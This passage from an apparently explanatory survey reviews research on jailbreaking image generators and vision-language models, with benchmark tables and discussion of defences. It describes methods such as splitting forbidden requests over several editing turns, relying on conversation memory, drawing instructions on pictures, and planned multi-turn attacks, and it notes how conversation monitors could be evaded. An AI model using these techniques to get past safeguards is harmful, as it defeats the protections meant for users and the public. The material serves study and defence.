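- **In a series.** The user asks for several pictures that are each harmless but convey something hateful when people look at them in order.

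A check on the finished image can still catch step-by-step editing and memory attacks, because both end in a single forbidden picture, whereas no picture in a series is forbidden on its own.

### A purple umbrella in four turns

Suppose again that a product is not allowed to produce pictures of purple umbrellas. The table shows a conversation that ends in such a picture, and what three kinds of check would find at each turn. The text check covers only the latest message, and the image check covers only the latest picture. The whole-conversation check covers every message and picture so far, and runs before the model generates the next picture.

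| Turn | The user's message | Text check | Image check | Whole-conversation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a woman with a yellow umbrella at a rainy crossing. | An umbrella in a permitted colour | A yellow umbrella | A request for a yellow umbrella |
| 2 | Give her a purple scarf. | A purple scarf, which is permitted | A yellow umbrella and a purple scarf | An umbrella and the colour purple, but on different objects |
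| 3 | Take away the parked cars. | Nothing about umbrellas or colours | The same woman on an emptier street | No change |
| 4 | Make the thing in her hand match her scarf. | No umbrella and no colour | A purple umbrella, which the check can withhold | A request for a purple umbrella, which the check can refuse |

The text check passes all four messages. The image check catches the violation, but only after the model has drawn it, and if the check misreads the picture, no later check can catch the mistake. The whole-conversation check can work out what the last message means. A check that compares the message with the current picture could too, because the scarf and the umbrella are both visible.

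That comparison fails if the missing piece is only in the memory. For example, the user might say in the second turn that her school colour was purple, without asking for anything purple, and in the fourth turn ask for an umbrella in her school colour. The current picture contains no purple, so the check needs the earlier message.

As an example of a series, suppose the rule forbids any suggestion that the family cat ate the birthday cake. The user asks in turn for pictures of a cake on a table, a cat at the kitchen door, an empty plate and a cat asleep in the sun. An image check would be right to pass each picture on its own, but read together as a comic strip, the four pictures imply that the cat ate the cake.

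Developers who check the whole conversation still have to decide when to intervene. A product that stopped the umbrella conversation at the second turn would also refuse everyone who wants an umbrella and a purple scarf in the same picture. The user can also save a picture and continue in a new conversation, where the check no longer has the earlier messages.

### Early attacks on editing and memory

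*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of step-by-step editing. The researchers collected 150 harmful requests that four image services of the time all refused when asked directly. A language model then broke each request into sequences of edits that insert, delete or replace words, letters or objects, and the researchers checked the results by hand. This produced 1,070 sequences, about seven per request.

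A sequence succeeded if the service did not refuse and most annotators judged the picture harmful. The success rates were 62.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 54.8 per cent for GPT-4V, 32.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 and 27.6 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A comparison with other methods used 50 of the requests and counted success by request instead of by sequence. The attack succeeded on 60 to 86 per cent of these requests, while five methods that only added persuasive wording to the direct request never exceeded 14 per cent. Some of that advantage probably comes from extra attempts, since each request had several sequences.

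Only 19.3 per cent of the test cases involved purely pictorial content. The others asked for slogans, so the results mainly show that the services failed to recognise a forbidden sentence when users assembled it piece by piece. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, requiring the model to describe the intended picture before drawing it. The description makes the end result explicit, and they report that this stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks.

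An attack called Inception, from *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), uses the conversation's memory instead. The researchers developed it against a test system that used one OpenAI moderation tool to check incoming text and another to check outgoing images. They then sent the resulting prompts to the image services in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whose safeguards they didn't know, and concluded that the attack was practical there too.

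### Four turns compared with one

Wang and colleagues could not show whether conversation makes a product less safe overall, because they had removed every request that any of the services accepted directly. UniSAFE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because it tests several kinds of task with the same forbidden result as the target.

The construction begins with what the researchers call an unsafe trigger, the smallest concrete element that makes a result a violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro put each trigger into an otherwise harmless context to create a target, and then wrote a version of that target for every task. There are four tasks with image output. For a purple umbrella, they might look like this:

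- *Text-to-image*: a description of the finished scene.
- *Image editing*: a photograph of a woman with a yellow umbrella and a purple scarf, and an instruction to make the two match.
- *Image composition*: a photograph of the umbrella, a second photograph of a purple door, and an instruction to combine them.
- *Multi-turn editing*: a conversation like the one in the table. The first turn creates a harmless picture, the next two add context, and the fourth completes the violation with a short, ordinary instruction.

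The three tasks with text output use their own targets. One gives the model a typed request, one shows the request as text in an image, and one splits it between an image and a question. The benchmark has 6,802 scenarios, built from 781 targets for image output and 1,226 for text output. Two experts reviewed each template, and a third settled disagreements.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and 13 open models. Ten of the 15 could do multi-turn editing. The table gives their attack success rates in per cent, with a dash where a model does not support the task.

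| Model | Text-to-image | Image editing | Image composition | Multi-turn editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | – | 42.7 |
| UniLiP | 60.5 | 36.2 | – | 46.7 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | – | 23.0 |
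| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |

Four others (Show-o, Show-o2, BLIP3-o and Janus-Pro) could make images only from text, and their success rates were between 60.6 and 65.8 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL was tested only on the text tasks.

Multi-turn editing succeeded more often than a single text request against the two commercial products, by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5. The increase appeared for both products with all three judge models. It was moderate, though, and combining two pictures was more effective against GPT-5 than four turns of editing.

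Multi-turn editing succeeded less often than a single text request against all eight open models in the table. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often fail to understand complex instructions and draw something arbitrary, which tends to be harmless. The models are unlikely to be better at detecting gradual attacks, because the open models in the study showed no sign of refusing anything.

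Evidence for this comes from single requests. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) investigated why newer unified models produce more unsafe images than Stable Diffusion, an older type of image model. With external safeguards switched off, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned garbled pictures for 80.0 per cent of a set of complicated unsafe prompts and 75.5 per cent of harmless versions of the same prompts, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. An automatic classifier rated nearly all the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. None of the five unified models returned garbled pictures for more than 5.5 per cent of the prompts in either set.

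The weak models' multi-turn scores also depend heavily on the judge. SEED-X's success rate was 2.2 per cent when judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.6 per cent by Qwen2.5-VL and 39.0 per cent by GPT-5 nano. Lee and colleagues argue that any one of their judges would have been enough, because average scores from judges and human raters correlated strongly. That may hold for ranking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen-Image, the three targets in the human comparison, but it is much less convincing for a model whose pictures are hard to interpret.

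UniSAFE is a fixed test, so the increases for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 do not show how much four turns would help an attacker who adapted each message to the previous picture.

For GPT-5, whether the output was text or an image made a bigger difference than the number of turns. Attacks succeeded between 5.5 and 12.7 per cent of the time on the three text tasks, and between 26.4 and 34.8 per cent on the four image tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 sometimes refused text requests themselves, but only the surrounding system refused image requests. If that system misses a gradual attack, the model apparently provides little further protection.

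### Harmless panels, hateful stories

A Nazi picture book from 1936 shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later picture, the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Neither picture shows him cheating them, but the order invites the antisemitic conclusion that he did. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether image models will produce such stories.

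The researchers collected 4,151 posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum known for extremist content, over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators looked for posts with at least two parts whose relationship was essential to the meaning, and agreed on 217. They then selected the 64 whose complete story harmed an identifiable group. The researchers removed nine that involved the sexual exploitation of minors, which left 55.

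The researchers rewrote each story by hand as two to five picture requests, none of which contained openly hateful language or imagery. Versions in two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles brought the total to 330 scripts. Each of five models received every script three times, making 4,950 conversations. If a model refused a panel, the researchers sent the same request once more, and if it failed again they counted the story as incomplete. Two annotators judged whether each complete story conveyed a hateful message. They agreed in 95.2 per cent of cases, and a third annotator decided the rest.

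| Model | Incomplete stories (%) | Hateful, English (%) | Hateful, Chinese (%) | Hateful, both languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2 | 96.9 | 64.3 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1 | 99.0 | 66.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 |

The percentages of hateful stories are based only on stories with all their panels. If incomplete stories count as failed attacks, the rates fall to between about 79 and 94 per cent. As with the open models in UniSAFE, the lowest figures reflect a lack of skill. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 often garbled Chinese lettering, and a story whose point is in a speech bubble loses its meaning if the text is illegible.

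Leng and colleagues accessed the models through their developer APIs, with default settings. ChatGPT or the Gemini app may have other safeguards, so the rates there could differ.

The researchers tested detectors on 969 hateful stories from the three models that handled both languages well. For comparison, they also made 990 harmless stories with the same settings and similar characters but without the hateful message, so a detector could not do well just by flagging every story about a particular group.

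Leng and colleagues joined all the panels into one tall picture for detectors that accept only one image, and gave the other detectors the panels as an ordered set. They report no scores for detectors that examined one panel at a time, so even the image-level results below come from detectors that received the whole story. The table gives each detector's recall on the hateful stories and the share of harmless stories it flagged by mistake.

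| Detector | Input | Recall (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Joined picture | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Joined picture | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Q16 | Joined picture | 34.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Joined picture | 51.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Joined picture | 66.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | Joined picture | 80.2 | 0.3 |
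| Llama Guard 4 | Ordered set | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordered set | 25.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordered set | 48.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ordered set | 67.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | Ordered set | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL after extra training | Ordered set | 78.9 | 5.9 |

Providing the panels as a set made little difference to the two models tested both ways. Requiring a description first helped much more. Extra training on 400 example stories tripled Qwen2.5-VL's recall but caused more false alarms. Its recall was only slightly lower, at 76.7 per cent, on stories that were not in the training examples in any form.

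The best results came from monitoring the conversation instead of the finished pictures. Before each new panel, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received all the user's requests so far and could end the session. It stopped 97.3 per cent of 110 hateful scripts before the last panel and wrongly stopped two of 110 harmless ones. In a variant where the user supplied the first picture, the monitor also received that picture. It caught 92.6 per cent of the 969 hateful stories and raised no false alarms.

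These figures are impressive for a fairly simple safeguard, but the scripts were not written to get past it. An attacker who knew that a monitor was reading the whole conversation could try to make the requests more ambiguous, or spread the panels over several conversations. Only a company with access to the conversation can use the monitor. A social network that receives the finished comic has to work from the pictures, where the best recall was 80.2 per cent.

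Leng and colleagues used a separate model as the monitor because image generators are poor at judging their own conversations. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Image for a verdict on 100 stories, it was right only 68 per cent of the time, partly because it often returned a new picture instead of an answer.

### Instructions drawn on the picture

All these conversations use typed messages, but current editing models can also follow instructions that the user marks on the picture. To ask for a purple umbrella, a user could circle the yellow one in a photograph and draw an arrow to it from a dab of purple paint, or write the instruction next to it. The text box can stay empty, so a text check has nothing to examine. A harmful request made this way is still a jailbreak, not a visual injection.

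*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces IESBench, a benchmark that tests such requests with 1,054 marked-up images in 15 categories, from violations of individual rights to risks to society. The researchers started with harmless images, marked the area to change and added the instruction as words or symbols. They tested four commercial and three open models on single-turn requests with no typed text.

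The reported success rates were 80.9 per cent for Nano Banana Pro and 70.1 per cent for GPT Image 1.5 (70.3 in the detailed results). A request counted as a success if it got past the safeguards, even if the resulting picture was blurred or harmless. A stricter measure counted only valid edits that the judge model rated at least 4 out of 5 for harm. By that measure, the rates were 70.6 per cent for Nano Banana Pro and 52.0 per cent for GPT Image 1.5.

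The other two commercial models, Seedream 4.5 and the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit, let through more than 94 per cent of the requests. The open models had no safeguards to block requests, so the attack success rate against them was 100 per cent by definition. Results for the commercial models also varied by subject. GPT Image 1.5 let through 95.7 per cent of requests to tamper with copyright marks, compared with 41.3 per cent for Nano Banana Pro.

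Hou and colleagues also submitted about a fifth of the requests as typed text to find out how much the drawing itself contributed.

| Model | Past safeguards, typed (%) | Past safeguards, drawn (%) | Valid and harmful, typed (%) | Valid and harmful, drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 54.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8 | 84.4 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8 | 96.1 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
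| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 86.3 | 84.9 |

Drawing the request instead of typing it helped attackers most against the two models that were best at refusing typed requests. But for GPT Image 1.5, the rate of harmful edits rose only about half as much as the rate of requests that got through. Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 produced slightly fewer harmful edits from drawn requests than from typed ones, partly because they sometimes misread the marks.

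UniSAFE found the opposite for requests that ask for text. When Lee and colleagues presented requests as lettering in a picture instead of typing them, the success rate fell from 6.2 to 5.5 per cent for GPT-5 and from 36.4 to 26.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Putting a request into a picture is therefore not a reliable way around safeguards in general. It may work better for image editing because refusals there depend more on filters around the model, and Hou and colleagues argue that developers have designed such filters mainly for text. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and requests.

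Hou and colleagues' own defence uses the vision-language model that Qwen-Image-Edit already contains for interpreting requests. Before editing begins, this model must reason in writing about whether the result would be acceptable. This step reduced the attack success rate against the local version of Qwen-Image-Edit from 100 to 66.9 per cent, and the rate of valid, harmful edits from 90.3 to 61.7 per cent. In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless markings, the defence detected 75 per cent of the attacks with written reasoning and only about half without it. Describing the picture first had also helped against step-by-step editing and hateful stories, but here most attacks still succeeded.

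GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro are no longer their developers' newest models. Leng and colleagues tested the more recent GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Image, but with typed requests, so their results do not show whether these models are better at refusing drawn ones.

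## Adversarial conversations about an image

When the target is a vision-language model, the picture is part of the prompt and the forbidden output is text, such as a set of instructions. The user is still the attacker, so the attack is a jailbreak. A picture can help the attacker in three ways, and a defence that works against one may have no effect on the others.

### What the picture contributes

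Suppose a model is not allowed to help anyone open a certain wooden puzzle box. The table shows three attempts to get its help, and what a text-recognition program would find in each picture.

| What the picture does | What the user sends | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| It carries the request | A photograph of a handwritten note asking how to open the box | The whole request |
| It disturbs the model | A typed request, and a beach photograph whose pixels the user has altered by calculation | Nothing |
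| It supplies information | The maker's drawing of the box, and the typed question "Which panel moves first?" | Part letters and measurements |

Photographing the note instead of typing its words helps the user only if the safeguards treat text in images less strictly than typed text.

The beach photograph looks ordinary, but the altered pixels change the vectors that reach the language model and make a refusal less likely. Calculating such changes normally requires access to the model's weights, which commercial developers do not give out. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) both exclude such attacks from their experiments for that reason.

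The maker's drawing contains nothing hidden, and the typed question is harmless on its own. The model breaks the rule only if it works out from the drawing how the panels interlock. Zhang and colleagues call this visual exclusivity, because only the image contains the information needed for the harmful answer.

### Reading out the lettering

An obvious defence is to extract any lettering from a picture and pass it to the filter that checks typed messages. This works for the handwritten note, because the filter gets the same words as if the user had typed them. It fails for the drawing, where the extracted text might be "A, B, C, 40 mm", which contains neither a request nor any hint that the parts belong to a puzzle box. The important information is how the parts fit together, which the drawing shows with lines.

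*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, June 2025) gave three models the same harmful requests as typed text and as black lettering on a white background. It used three samples of 140 requests, each in seven languages. For requests in Slovenian, the attack success rate was higher with lettering than with typed text, rising from 2 to 21 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini, from 5 to 22 per cent with Llama 4 Scout and from 9 to 29 per cent with Qwen2-VL. In English, it rose only from 1 to 5 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini and from 2 to 3 per cent with Qwen2-VL, and fell from 11 to 4 per cent with Llama 4 Scout. Poor machine translation alone cannot explain the increase in Slovenian, because both versions used the same translations.

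Plain lettering in English now rarely works against some commercial models. Chen and colleagues tried a published attack of this type on 313 harmful requests. It succeeded on none of them against GPT-4o, 1 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73 per cent against GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model. Disguised lettering, which the model has to decode first, succeeded 81 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 2 per cent against Claude. To protect a model, a text reader must therefore be able to decode any lettering the model can.

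### VE-Safety

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, VE-Safety, for pictures that supply information. It contains 440 pairs, each with a picture and a harmful goal, in 15 categories that they derived from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The pictures are real and come from the internet. They include circuit diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images.

A pair belongs in the benchmark if it meets three conditions. Let J be 1 if an answer achieves the harmful goal and 0 otherwise.

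1. A text-only model that receives the question, or a paraphrase of it, has an average J of about 0.
2. A capable vision-language model that receives the picture and the question, or a series of questions, has an average J well above 0.
3. A text-only model that receives the question and a written description of the picture still has an average J of about 0. The description may be up to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

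The third condition excludes lettering, because a transcript would contain the whole request. A labelled diagram can still qualify if the answer depends on how its parts relate.

The researchers inspected every pair by hand. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the questions without the pictures, in ten paraphrases each, and it achieved none of the 440 goals. Descriptions of the pictures did not help either. Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs and all agreed on 96.

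Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures without the picture may be refusals rather than signs of missing information, which weakens these zeros as evidence. The model refuses many harmful requests, and even with the picture it answered only 8.4 per cent of direct requests in the main test. A model without safety training would have been a better choice for this check.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that filters which work from descriptions cannot stop such attacks, because a description leaves out the structural detail that the harmful answer needs. But a filter can reject a question without being able to answer it. The description "a technical drawing of a puzzle box" is useless to someone who wants to open the box, yet it gives a filter enough information to reject a question about which panel moves first. The third condition shows that a description cannot replace the picture for the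 attacker, but the benchmark does not establish whether a description is enough for a filter.

### Planned conversations about a drawing

The main experiment used 320 of the pairs to compare single questions with conversations of up to ten turns. Zhang and colleagues' own attacker is a small open model that plans the whole conversation in advance, including any changes to the picture. They trained it on 80 other pairs. For each pair, it produced four plans, a judge model scored the resulting conversations, and the training favoured plans whose conversations scored above the average of the four.

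A conversation counted as a success only if the answer gave specific instructions, drawn from the picture, that served the harmful goal. General remarks about the subject did not count. The table gives success rates as percentages. The lettering attack is the plain one described above, and the escalating attack is an older method that uses several turns of text.

| Target | Direct request | Lettering | Escalating text | Planned conversation |
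|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 13.4 | 23.8 | 21.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.7 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

The planned conversations succeeded against GPT-5 with 44 of the 320 pairs, while direct requests succeeded with 2. A test limited to direct requests would have made GPT-5 look almost perfectly safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 against this attacker and in every other column.

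The last column reflects the combined effect of informative pictures and lettering, because by default the attacker also delivered its final question as lettering. When Zhang and colleagues ran the attack without this step on two of the models, the success rate fell from 46.3 to 41.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 54.4 to 53.1 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, so most of the successes did not need the lettering.

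The rates also depend on the attacker having trained against its target. An attacker trained against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 29.7 per cent of conversations. However, training against a leading commercial model such as GPT-5 cost only about 30 dollars. Making more attempts without training was less effective. When the researchers took the best of 16 plans from the untrained model, the rate against Claude was 15.9 per cent.

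Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter that checked both text and images before they reached the model, reduced the success rate of direct requests to Qwen3-VL-8B from 11.9 to 0.3 per cent. It reduced the rate for planned conversations only from 54.4 to 49.4 per cent, because each turn contained little that was objectionable by itself.

Testers who want to repeat these experiments may have trouble finding a model to act as the attacker. GPT-5 refused to write a plan for any of the 320 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues have kept the weights of their trained attacker private to avoid misuse.

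### Scenes that imply a request

A picture can also show what a question is for. Suppose a model is not allowed to help children reach the biscuit tin. A user uploads a photograph of a child on a stool, reaching for the tin on a high shelf, and asks what the child should do next. The question does not mention biscuits, but a helpful answer would break the rule.

In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with SceneSafetyBench. They collected 75 photographs of situations before, during or after a harmful activity and wrote a question for each. Adding four restyled versions of each photograph, such as a pencil sketch, brought the total to 375 tests, each consisting of one picture and one question.

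All eight models tested gave harmful help in a large share of cases. The rates were 66.7 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 54.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 45.6 and 72.3 per cent for five open models. The style of the picture made little difference. The threshold was fairly low, since an answer counted as a success if the judge model gave it at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and at least 3 out of 5 for both detail and fit with the harmful goal. VE-Safety uses a stricter standard, so its rates are not comparable with these.

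In a related experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, Wu and colleagues measured how much the pictures contributed. They turned harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set, into scenes and typed questions that implied the same goals. The questions succeeded in 6.84 per cent of cases without the pictures and in 94.81 per cent with them. The original requests, as plain text, also succeeded in 6.84 per cent of cases, and on the same items as the questions alone. That is a strange coincidence for such different inputs, and it makes the 6.84 per cent figure for the questions less trustworthy than the 94.81 per cent figure.

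The judge found that the model's answers without pictures often missed the harmful goal, as expected when the question alone does not reveal it. The low scores therefore do not mean that the model recognised the danger. Llama Guard 3, a text filter, flagged none of the typed questions, and ShieldGemma 2, an image filter, blocked 21.8 per cent of the scenes.

### MMDS, a set of labelled conversations

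Wu and colleagues' benchmark has only single questions, and the planned conversations from VE-Safety each ended with a verdict on one answer. Training a filter for whole conversations requires many labelled examples, and MMDS, the dataset in *LLaVAShield*, has 4,484.

The researchers wrote a taxonomy of risks with 8 main categories and 60 subcategories. A language model generated more harmful goals from one example per subcategory, and 348 remained after quality checks. The researchers matched pictures from web searches to each goal. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, played the attacker against GPT-4o and against a second copy of itself. The attacker tried several continuations of a conversation and pursued the promising ones. After each reply, GPT-4o rated the combined harm of all the replies so far from 1 to 5.

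This produced 756 unsafe conversations. The researchers added 2,000 safe ones from an existing dataset and 1,728 modified versions. In some of the modified versions, a language model had rewritten the assistant's harmful answers as acceptable ones, which gives a filter examples of acceptable responses to unsafe users. Each conversation has separate verdicts for the user and the assistant, any rule that each broke, and a written reason.

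The 756 unsafe conversations are not a success rate, because the search could produce several from the same goal and the researchers kept only those that passed their screening. The attacker could use a picture either to replace a sensitive word or to add information. The safe conversations come from a different source, so a filter could learn to recognise the style of each source instead of the harm. The rewritten answers reduce this problem for verdicts on the assistant, but it remains for verdicts on the user, because every user in the conversations with the attacker is labelled "unsafe".

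### MUSE and changes of medium

Switching between kinds of input mid-conversation might get past a model's safeguards if the model handles one kind less well than another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with *MUSE*, a platform that can convert each of the attacker's messages into speech, video or lettering in a picture before it reaches the target. The words stay the same, so the experiment covers only media that carry a request.

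The full study had about 11,700 runs, covering 200 harmful goals and six models. GPT-4o was the attacker and had up to ten turns. A separate model, GPT-5.2, judged whether the result was full compliance, partial compliance, a refusal or an unusable answer. The first pair of columns in the table shows the percentage of single direct requests that each model refused, either typed or as lettering in a picture. The second pair shows the percentage of gradually escalating conversations that led to full compliance, either with typed messages only or with a changing medium. For Claude and GPT-4o, the medium switched between text and pictures. For the other models, it also included speech and video.

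| Target | Refused, typed | Refused, as a picture | Full compliance, typed | Full compliance, changing medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 | 27 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 | 50 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | 28 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 | 34 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues compared fixed and changing media for two attack methods and six models, once counting only full compliance and once including partial compliance. Changing the medium produced no clear gain for the attacker in any of these 24 comparisons. It produced a loss whose confidence interval excluded zero in six of them, but only one loss remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

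When Wang and colleagues included every run, they found no sign that changing the medium made escalating conversations succeed faster. Among only the conversations that succeeded, those with a changing medium took fewer turns on average for all six models, such as 4.5 instead of 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But that average excludes failures. If changing the medium mainly stops attacks that would have succeeded late, the remaining successes will be earlier on average even though the attacker has gained nothing.

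The choice of attacker mattered far more than the medium. On 50 of the goals, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised the average rate of full compliance in escalating typed conversations from 25 to 69 per cent.

GPT-4o had a low refusal rate for pictures, but many of its other replies were unusable, and the judge classified none of the valid ones as full compliance. A tester who recorded only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the model had a serious weakness.

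### Does safety training on text carry over to images?

Developers first trained language models to refuse harmful typed requests and later added the ability to see. A common argument holds that this safety training fails to carry over to images. It has three premises:

1. Models answer requests with an image that they refuse as text.
2. The image causes the difference.
3. This is true of current models.

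The Slovenian results support the first premise for the three models that Derner and Batistič tested in 2025. In English, the evidence is mixed at best. Five of the six models in MUSE refused pictured requests about as often as typed ones or slightly more often, and in the earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues, lettering was less successful than typing against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. VE-Safety and SceneSafetyBench can't support the premise because their questions have no equivalent in text. A model that explains a drawing it should not explain may never have learned to recognise that kind of request, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean that it lost a refusal learned from text.

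Chen and colleagues tested the second premise most directly, using the same 313 harmful requests under different conditions. Against GPT-4o, the typed request alone succeeded in 1.3 per cent of cases. With a harmless, unrelated picture the rate was 0.0 per cent, and with a picture designed as an attack it was 28.4 per cent. The pattern was similar for the other models, with one exception. Adding an image therefore does not by itself stop a model from applying what it has learned from text. Something about the attack picture does make a difference, but the picture also contained parts of the request as lettering, so the comparison changed both how the request reached the model and what accompanied it.

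The researchers then tried to find out which property of the picture was responsible. They kept the instruction identical and measured each picture's complexity, file size, origin and relation to the request. They credited a property with an effect only if no other measured property changed with it. Five comparisons showed statistically reliable differences, but only one met this standard. In that comparison, they swapped the accompanying scenes between requests so that they no longer matched, and success against Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 11.9 percentage points. They found no significant effect from swapping scenes on the other four models in the main study.

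Incidental details could matter more. Two versions of the same attack picture, with different white padding and borders, had success rates of 60 and 41 per cent against Gemma-3-4B. A benchmark that compares two attacks with differently made pictures may therefore lead researchers to credit the wrong feature. The number of distinct distracting pictures, which an earlier explanation treated as important, had no detectable effect in a controlled version. The study supports a weaker form of the second premise, that some images make a difference on some models, though the reasons remain mostly unknown.

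In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an additional step with images made models safer. Some systems let a model call a program that edits or marks a picture and returns the result. Tian and colleagues had models complete a harmless task with such a program, then gave them one of 202 harmful questions with a picture from MM-SafetyBench. For comparison, they asked the same questions directly, after an ordinary text-only exchange, and after a harmful text-only exchange. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

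| Target | Asked directly | After an ordinary text exchange | After a harmful text exchange | After a task with an image tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 54.0 | 51.0 | 46.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 43.1 | 48.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 23.8 |
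| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 22.3 |

The success rate fell for all seven models after the image-tool task, while a text exchange changed it much less. The content of the returned picture made little difference. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate was 24.8 per cent with a harmless substitute picture, 26.2 per cent with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7 per cent with a blank or noisy one. An earlier picture without the tool did not produce a similar drop, and the rate stayed between 35.6 and 38.1 per cent.

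To explain this, Tian and colleagues compared the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions with and without the tool task. They propose that the average difference between the two states moves the model towards refusal. Interventions on the model's internal activity supported this explanation, but only for this one small model.

Every harmful question in the study came with a picture, so the results do not show whether the models would have refused the same questions as text. The results do count against a simple version of the argument, because the models received no further safety training between the two conditions, yet after the tool task they resisted some questions that they would otherwise have answered. In those cases, the models could already refuse a question with a picture, but asking it directly did not trigger a refusal.

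For current models, whether the third premise holds depends on whether the picture spells out the request or implies it through a scene. In MUSE, there was no sign that plain lettering weakens refusals in the newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash often gave harmful help when a scene implied the request. To fix those failures, developers would have to teach the models to recognize what a picture and a question mean together, since reading pictured text more carefully would not help.

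Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, report that models with safety training on single questions about pictures still gave harmful answers in longer conversations. They generated 11,270 training conversations with pictures and used 7,000 of them to train two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The training gave extra weight to turns where a model sometimes answered safely and sometimes did not. Attack success fell by more than 10 per cent and the models' answers became more helpful, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more often.

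## Instructions planted in what the model sees

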